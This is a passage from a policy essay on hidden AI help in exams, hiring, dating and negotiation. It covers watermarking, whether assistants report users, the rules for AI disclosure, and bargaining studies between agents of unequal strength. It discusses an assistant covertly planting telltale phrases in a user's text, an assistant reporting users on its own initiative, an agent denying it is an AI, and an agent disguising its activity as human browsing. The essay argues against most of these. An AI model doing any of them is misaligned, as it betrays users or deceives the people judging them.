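A watermark is harder to remove, but it also marks the work of people who had permission. The EU's marking duty exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's input. It also doesn't cover source code, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A job applicant who secretly uses AI on a coding test may therefore hand in unmarked code, while an applicant with permission to use AI sends a marked cover letter.

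An assistant could also plant a telltale phrase in the essay of a user it suspects of cheating. This would catch some cheats, but it would betray the user. OpenAI tells its assistant not to change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to be open about it when it holds back help. A publicly announced watermark is much fairer, because it doesn't single anyone out and users can find out about it before they start.

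An assistant can offer to draft an honest note about what it did, rather than labelling the text on its own initiative. The user can decline, so only those who choose to disclose risk a penalty for disclosing. Good wording may also reduce that penalty a little, as it did in Atlassian's experiment with office workers.

### Reporting the user

The best argument for reporting is that hidden help harms people, such as examiners and other candidates, who usually have no good way to discover it. The assistant may have the strongest evidence of it, which is the user's own statement. The harm can also be serious, since someone who cheats through medical exams may later injure patients.

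One argument against reporting users is that the assistant would often be guessing. Even if 95% of users who say they are sitting an exam are cheating, reporting 1,000 of them would mean accusing 50 innocent people. Wrongly reporting an honest person could start a disciplinary case, whereas wrongly refusing to help them would waste some of their time. Anthropic treats the use of its products to make findings of academic misconduct as high-risk. A customer who bases such a finding on Claude's recommendation must have a qualified person review it first and must tell the accused student that AI was involved. An assistant that reported users on its own initiative would start such cases before anyone had checked its suspicions.

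The other reply is that reporting breaks a confidence. OpenAI tells its assistant, when in doubt, to treat private material from users as confidential. For instance, the assistant may suggest how a user could settle a dispute with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own. Human professionals have similar duties, and the exceptions to those duties help show how serious a wrong must be to justify reporting it.

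Lawyers have some of the strictest duties on confidentiality and disclosure. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may break a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, or to prevent the client from using the lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud that would cause someone substantial financial loss. A student who tells a lawyer about cheating in an exam can normally expect the lawyer to keep it secret. But a lawyer who learns that important evidence she gave a court is false must correct it, by telling the court if necessary.

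Doctors may also break a confidence to protect other people from serious harm. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under British guidance, doctors should first try to persuade a patient who is unfit to drive to stop driving, and should contact the licensing agency if the patient continues.

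Tutors are different because their duties depend on who employs them. A tutor employed by a university often has to report suspected cheating, and students can find that out in advance. A private tutor can refuse to help a cheat but rarely has to tell the school.

A general assistant is most like the private tutor. Cheating in one exam is also far less serious than the dangers that allow a doctor or lawyer to break confidentiality. Even in medical training, the harm to patients is remote, and the medical school can protect them much better by supervising its exams than an assistant can by reporting students. A tutoring product that a university provides is more like a member of staff, so it could reasonably report misconduct if it told students before they began that it would.

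Reporting by general assistants would also soon stop working, because cheaters would learn not to mention the exam. Honest students might become afraid to ask whether the rules allow AI.

### Four kinds of support

An assistant can contribute to hidden help in four ways:

1. It produces the content, such as an essay or an interview answer.
2. It makes the content sound like the user, for example by imitating their old essays.
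3. It disguises the content's AI origin from a check, such as a detector or a watermark test.
4. It writes or speaks a false denial that AI was involved.

The assistant's responsibility seems to grow with each step. Many people have an honest reason to want an essay, fewer have an honest reason to want one that repeats their usual grammatical mistakes, and almost nobody has an honest use for a signed statement that they know to be false. Askell and colleagues consider a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to someone who then breaks in. An assistant that writes a sample essay is like the teacher, while one that rewrites an essay "so Turnitin won't know ChatGPT wrote it" is more like a locksmith who opens a door for a customer who has admitted that the house isn't theirs.

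However, the assistant often contributes less at each step in the series. The essay makes up nearly all of the dishonest submission, while the denial may be one line that the student could easily type. If nobody asks about AI, the student may need only the essay, and the other students lose just as much.

An assistant usually knows more about a deception when it is asked to help hide AI use than when it is asked to do the work itself. Most people who ask for an essay don't say what they will do with it, while someone who asks for a false denial has often revealed that it is false. But doing the work can sometimes be worse than helping to hide its source. An assistant that answers a question after the user has said that the exam bans AI is more to blame than one that makes a speech sound like the politician who will deliver it. The kind of help is therefore a useful clue to how responsible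 the assistant is, but what the user has revealed matters more.

A harder case is a student who wrote her own essay in her second language. She has read that detectors wrongly flag writers like her, and asks an assistant to make her prose plainer so that nobody thinks it came from an AI. Her request resembles one to disguise AI origin from a check, but she wants the judge to believe the truth, that she wrote the essay herself.

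A full rewrite would still be a bad way to help her. It would turn her own essay into a partly AI-written one, which her course may forbid. It could also make a false accusation more likely, since detectors often flag human writing that an AI has polished. Making the prose plainer may not help either, because some detectors misclassify simple writing as AI text.

The assistant would do better to point out the stiff sentences and let her rewrite them. It should also suggest that she keep her notes and earlier drafts, which protect her against an accusation better than any change of style. A cheat could tell the same story about an essay ChatGPT wrote, and the assistant couldn't tell the difference. But comments that the user has to apply by hand would help the cheat much less than a finished rewrite.

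If a user has said that an AI wrote their essay and that the course bans AI, the assistant should refuse to help get the essay past a detector. Disguising AI text is not always wrong, though, because researchers who test detectors need samples of disguised text.

### When the assistant speaks to the judge

Some users let an AI agent talk directly to the person judging them, so the agent makes the statements itself. For example, a dating app user may have it chat with a match, or a freelancer may have it answer a client's messages.

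If the match or client sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI, the agent should say yes. Confidentiality may be a reason not to reveal the user's private information, but it doesn't justify a lie. Similarly, a lawyer can keep a client's secrets but may not knowingly lie to the court for the client.

The companies' rules mostly support this answer. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest with the other side in a negotiation, even though Claude doesn't represent that side's interests. Anthropic also requires consumer-facing chatbots and agents built on Claude to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. Users can override OpenAI's rule against lying, so it might not stop an agent from denying that it is an AI. But they can't override a separate rule that requires the assistant to stay within the law.

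Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know from the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission says "directly" means that the AI itself communicates, without a human intermediary. The rule therefore covers a bot that chats with a dating match on its own, but not a suggested reply that a user reads and sends. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

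The Commission's non-binding guidelines are more detailed. According to *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, calling the system an "assistant" is not enough, and an agent acting autonomously must also disclose whom it is acting for and repeat this at key steps. Utah's law, which took effect in May 2024, requires less. Consumer-facing bots must disclose that they are AI when the consumer asks, the law firm Perkins Coie reports.

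Disclosure also matters because the judge may want to hold someone to what the agent promises. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that under ordinary agency law, someone who doesn't know that an agent is acting for another person can treat the agent as the person they are dealing with. This protects them if the agent is a human they can sue, but helps little if it is an AI system, which has no money and can't be sued. People therefore need to know who is behind the system.

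*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that agents should tell online platforms that they are agents, but by default prove only that someone has authorised them, without naming that person. This would protect the privacy of people who send an agent shopping. It wouldn't work in a contest, where the judge has to know which candidate the agent is speaking for.

An agent can also pass for its user without holding a conversation. Silent Student's agent enters answers through the student's own account. In a US case described by Baker McKenzie, an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent, alleging that the agent used customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. The district court temporarily barred the agent and was not persuaded that a user's permission to access a site necessarily extends to the user's agent. The order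 is on hold during an appeal. If the court's view is upheld, a student's right to log in to a course may not cover the student's agent.

The duty to admit to being an AI should not apply to disabled people who use speech software. If an interviewer asks such a candidate, "Am I talking to an AI?", the candidate can truthfully say that the voice is artificial but the words are their own.

An honest agent should also tell its user, before it sends the first message, that it will identify itself as an AI. A user who dislikes this can then write the messages themselves.

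### Eight requests

People who disagree about hidden help mostly hold one of three positions, stated here in simple forms:

- **Permissive:** users are responsible for what they do with an answer, so the assistant refuses only to write a statement that it knows is a lie to the judge.
- **Warning first:** the assistant mentions a possible problem once and then lets the user decide, but it also refuses to write a known lie.
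- **Restrictive:** the assistant gives only help that the judge has probably allowed or wouldn't mind.

The table applies them to eight requests.

| Request | Permissive | Warning first | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed exam question, when the user says the exam bans AI | Answers | Mentions the ban, then answers | Refuses |
| Take-home essay, with no rule mentioned | Writes it | Suggests checking the course rules, then writes it | Comments on the student's own draft |
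| Answers during a live interview | Answers | Suggests asking the interviewer, then answers | Refuses unless the employer allows AI |
| Move in a rated chess game still in progress | Gives a move | Mentions the rules, then gives a move | Refuses until the game is over |
| Dating reply that the user will send | Writes it | Mentions that the match may expect the user's own words, then writes it | Advises on what to say |
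| Application letter based on real experience | Writes it | Suggests checking the employer's AI policy, then writes it | Edits the applicant's own draft |
| Report for a client | Writes it | Suggests checking the contract, then writes it | Writes it if the client has agreed to AI use |
| Declaration of no AI use, from a user who has said they used it | Refuses | Refuses and offers an honest version | Refuses and offers an honest version |

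All three positions refuse to write the false declaration. Refusing does not hurt honest people, because none of them needs the statement, though a still more permissive assistant might write it because the user could type the same sentence in seconds. When a user asks OpenAI's assistant how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, it should decline and offer help with an appeal instead. Similarly, an assistant asked for a false declaration could help the student explain what they used AI for.

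All the positions also have the assistant give some help with essays, dating replies, application letters and client reports, though they sometimes differ on whether it should write the whole text. None of them requires the assistant to report anyone or to deny being an AI.

Positions differ most on live contests, where the restrictive one seems right. In the exam, a warning adds nothing because the user already knows about the ban. In the chess game, refusing will stop very few cheats, since chess engines are free, but it barely inconveniences honest players, who can analyse the position after the game. Interviews are less clear-cut because some employers now allow AI. A candidate who says the interviewer has agreed to it should get help, and one who isn't sure can ask the interviewer.

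For take-home essays, it is better for an assistant to warn the student first. The student may not know the rule, has time to check it, and may have a good reason for wanting an example. A warning also suits client reports, because a client may have agreed to some uses of AI and not others, as in Deloitte's case.

The permissive position is mostly right about the wording of dating replies and application letters, since many recipients care more about what the person means than how they phrase it. But the assistant shouldn't invent a love of climbing or a year of work experience. If a draft needs a detail the user hasn't supplied, the assistant should ask for it or leave a blank.

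## Who gains and who loses power

Power here means control over who gets scarce positions and over the information that judges use to decide. Hidden AI help can shift both kinds of control, and it affects a whole contest differently than it affects any one candidate.

### A contest for ten places

Suppose 100 equally good candidates compete for 10 places, and hidden help is so strong that anyone who uses it beats anyone who doesn't.

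| Candidates who use hidden help | Chance for each user | Chance for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 9% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | – |

When 20 candidates use AI help, they take all ten places and the other 80 get none. When all 100 use it, each has the same 10% chance as at the start but has paid for the help.

If a place is worth $10,000 and the help costs $200 in money and effort, each candidate gets $1,000 on average when nobody uses it and $800 when everybody does. All 100 would be better off if nobody used it. But a candidate who gives it up alone falls from $800 to nothing, and the first to use it when nobody else does gains $8,800. Each candidate therefore does better by using it, whatever the others do, which makes this a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

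Fines can break the pattern only if they are very large. To deter the first user, the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it must exceed $8,800. If one cheat in ten gets caught, the fine must exceed $88,000.

Smaller fines reduce cheating without helping honest candidates. Suppose fines average $2,300 per cheat, counting those who are never caught. Once 40 people use help, each has a 25% chance of a place. That chance is worth $2,500, which only covers the average fine and other costs, so nobody else gains by cheating. Those 40 still take all ten places. If the few who were caught lost their places, most of those places would go to cheats who weren't caught.

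It works better to make the help useless, as a well-supervised exam does, or to give everyone the same help openly. Real help is also weaker than in this example, and many people stay honest even when they lose out by doing so.

Judges can also remove the advantage of AI help by marking it down. At the American master's programme that banned AI, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, after adjusting for hundreds of details in the applications. The average user submitted 2.3 such essays and so lost about 3.5 points, though the true figure could be from about one to six. Applicants apparently didn't know this, because AI use kept rising. The estimate covers only essays that a detector flagged, so applicants who disguised their AI use well count as non-users in the data, and they may have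 gained from using AI.

### Does hidden help equalise?

Rich applicants had private help long before AI. Education Week (2024) reports that nearly a quarter of the students admitted to Harvard's class of 2027 paid a private admissions consultant, and that colleges allow such consultants but mostly give no guidance on AI. A chatbot offers poorer applicants some of the same help for little or nothing.

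AI also tends to improve weak writing the most. *Signaling in the Age of AI* found that Freelancer.com workers who had tailored their letters poorly to the job gained more from the site's AI tool than those who already tailored them well. In the master's programme, essays by international applicants improved more than those by Americans after ChatGPT appeared, mainly in grammar, style and clarity.

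Better writing doesn't always win more places, though. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. They estimated from the wording how much of each essay an AI had written, and classed applicants as poorer if their application fee was waived for financial need. In 2024 the estimated AI share averaged about 10% for poorer applicants and 8% for the rest.

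Poorer applicants therefore used AI slightly more, in line with the equalising claim, but using it seems to have hurt their chances more than it hurt other applicants'. Among applicants with similar grades and test scores, an essay estimated to be 13% AI text was associated with 22% lower odds of being admitted or waitlisted for poorer applicants, and 11% lower odds for the others. Lee and colleagues suspect that readers judge the authenticity of the two groups' essays differently. However, the study did not observe the readers, and the difference between the two reductions is uncertain.

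The gap between the two groups' success rates grew from 10.7 percentage points before ChatGPT to 14.0 points in 2024. AI may not be the cause. Rules on admissions tests changed because of the pandemic, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions. Either change could have affected poorer applicants more than others.

Access to AI is unequal too. Freelancer.com offered its tool only to members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month. Access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though this result does not hold in every check. Igor Chirikov, who led the *Science* study of students, told Kapoor that he expects the gap between rich and poor students to widen as more expensive models appear, because free tools are clunkier and have usage limits.

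That is a forecast, and cheap models may turn out to be good enough. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) considers this possible for most basic tasks. Whether a cheap model is good enough probably depends on the contest. A student who only needs a pass gains little from a better model once a free one can pass the course. When only ten out of 100 people win, a slightly better answer can decide who does, so a premium model may be worth paying for even if the free one is excellent.

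Some candidates are also more willing than others to break rules. In 2025, 69% of international applicants to the master's programme submitted at least one AI-written essay despite the ban, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. Many of the international applicants may just have wanted help with their English. But the people who lose places because they obey a ban are not always the privileged ones.

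In the *Science* study, women and low-income students used AI less than others. The income finding seems to conflict with the admissions essays, but the study asked about AI use in general. Women who avoid AI may lose places to men who use it secretly, while women who use it openly may face a larger penalty than men. Cheating was more common outside science and engineering, which matters more when an employer compares a history graduate's marks with an engineer's than within a single course, where students mostly compete with others in their own subject.

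The evidence so far suggests that hidden AI help equalises the quality of writing more than the results, and differences in skill at using AI may be part of the reason. Most workers on Freelancer.com sent the AI tool's cover letters almost unchanged, but the better writers spent longer editing them, and longer editing was associated with more job offers.

### When one side has a stronger agent

In most studies where AI helped weaker performers catch up, people used it as a tool. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold once AI agents carry out whole tasks themselves. If two people's agents bargain with each other, the person with the better agent may get the better deal.

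Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees. Each had $100 to spend and a Claude agent that bought and sold belongings for them without consulting them during the bargaining. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead, and nobody knew who had which.

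For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. That difference could easily be chance, since coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, but the experiment can't rule out that people noticed a little. The participants were colleagues trading things like ping-pong balls and an old bike, and someone selling a house would probably check the price more carefully.

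Everyone in this market knew that AI agents were doing the bargaining, but they didn't know how good each agent was. A rule that only requires people to disclose AI help would therefore not remove the advantage of having a stronger agent.

Simulated trade between companies gives a similar result. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 35% of the gains from trade when the seller used the larger GPT-5.2. When the models swapped roles, the buyer got 52%. The stronger model did better by holding out longer. Between models from different companies, however, capability rankings did not predict which would win. All these models are now out of date, so the gaps may have changed.

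The owner's skill at instructing an agent also matters. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results were at least as unequal as when people bargained in person, and some people were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue their goals. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, but that is only one kind of instruction.

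Hidden help can also benefit the other side. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three and decided privately whether to use AI. When players handed their turns to an AI agent, the gains of those bargaining without AI rose by 21.6%, because the agent proposed trades that suited both sides. Trade can make everyone better off, but in a contest for ten places, anyone who wins a place through hidden help takes it from someone else.

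People also have a reason to hide that an AI agent is acting for them. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. In groups that mixed the two labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. The penalty was about the same whether they were presented as an independent AI or as one acting for a person.

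In groups where every player was labeled AI, average earnings were only slightly lower than in groups where every player was labeled human. This makes sense, because no player in those groups could lose points to a rival who seemed human. If everyone who used an agent had to say so and did, the penalty would probably shrink as agents became common.

According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, advocates of AI agents have suggested giving everyone a basic agent, or using credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar strength. An examiner or employer could more simply give every candidate the same assistant, though some candidates would still be better at using it.

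### What judges turn to instead

Evaluators who can no longer trust a letter or an open test have to rely on other evidence. The clearest measurement of this shift comes from Freelancer.com. After the site introduced its AI tool, the link between a well-tailored letter and getting a reply from an employer weakened by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply strengthened by 22%. The score summarises past work on the site, so newcomers cannot have a good one, and established workers may have gained at their expense.

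The evidence that employers are returning to prestigious universities is weaker. In a survey of more than 150 companies by the research firm Veris Insights, 26% recruited from a short list of universities in 2025, up from 17% in 2022 (Angelo, 2026). If the earlier survey was about the same size, this nine-point rise has a margin of error of about nine points. The survey does not show that AI caused the change.

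Employers also have far more applications to sort. Recruiters now process about 291 for each person they hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to the recruiting company Ashby, in Axios (2026). Only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. An applicant with a friend inside the company may be able to bypass this screening, so referrals have probably become more valuable. That would favour people with good connections, but this is a guess.

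Closer supervision can help outsiders get in. McKinsey, Google and Cisco have brought back in-person interviews, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Cheating and Impersonation Prompt Return to In-Person Job Interviews*. Supervised tests are burdensome, but they let unknown candidates show what they can do, whereas recruiting only from a short list of universities shuts them out from the start. AI screening may occasionally help outsiders too. In a survey described by Employment Practices Solutions, about two-fifths of recruiters and hiring managers said AI interviews had helped them identify strong candidates they might otherwise have missed. Greenhouse, the software company behind the survey, sells hiring tools.

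Someone judging candidates who must choose between supervision and pedigree should therefore usually choose supervision. Employers may prefer pedigree because supervision is more expensive and relying on pedigree mostly harms people they never meet.

### Who holds the records

Freelancer.com records who clicks on its AI tool, which gives it information that employers lack. It also ranks the applicants for each job. The site could reveal who used the tool, keep that information secret or use it in the ranking, and neither workers nor employers could easily check which it did.

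Companies that run general assistants may hold even more sensitive records. A chat log could show that a judge or minister cheated in a law exam twenty years earlier. Someone with access to the log could use it for blackmail, and a leak could end a career. This is conjecture, since no case of an AI company using such records for leverage seems to be public. Deleting the logs promptly would remove most of the risk.

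### Office holders who secretly rely on AI

Some people who use hidden help to win a position may keep using it once they have the job. A minister could ask an assistant which hospital to close and present the answer as her own judgement, and a chief executive could do the same with a merger. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Leaders have always had advisers, as voters and company boards expect. A minister who asks an AI assistant for arguments and weighs them herself deceives hardly anyone. But if she simply adopts its answers, a system voters didn't choose is making the decisions, even though they chose her partly for her judgement. Even good results then give them little reason to keep her, because a rival could get the same advice.

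She should still be fully accountable, because she chose to rely on the assistant, did not disclose it and signed the decision. Canada's Federal Court and the Australian government take much the same view of lawyers and contractors.

But accountability also means being able to explain a decision, and a minister who didn't do the reasoning can't honestly explain it. A human adviser could answer a parliamentary committee's questions and could lose their job. An assistant can produce reasons on request, but those reasons may not be what led to its original answer. The company that made it can usually say truthfully that it didn't know what the minister was using it for.

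The problem grows if many office holders consult the same assistant. Suppose 500 mayors face the same question, and each has a separate adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, about 50 mayors will get it wrong, and they can learn from the other 450. If all 500 secretly ask one assistant that is also wrong 10% of the time, the average number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 10% chance that every mayor gets it wrong and none has a better example to learn from. Voters might also take the mayors' agreement as strong evidence because they don't know that it all came from one assistant.

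The assistant's maker would then influence all 500 decisions, whether it had trained the assistant to favour certain policies or had biased it by accident. This is probably the largest shift of power that hidden help could cause, and the most speculative.

Governments could reduce the danger by requiring officials to keep their questions and the AI assistant's answers on file, as they do with written advice from civil servants. An investigator could then see what an official asked and how closely they followed the answer. The file could stay confidential for some years, since officials need room to consider bad ideas before rejecting them. A minister could still avoid the record by using a personal phone, but that would break a clear rule.
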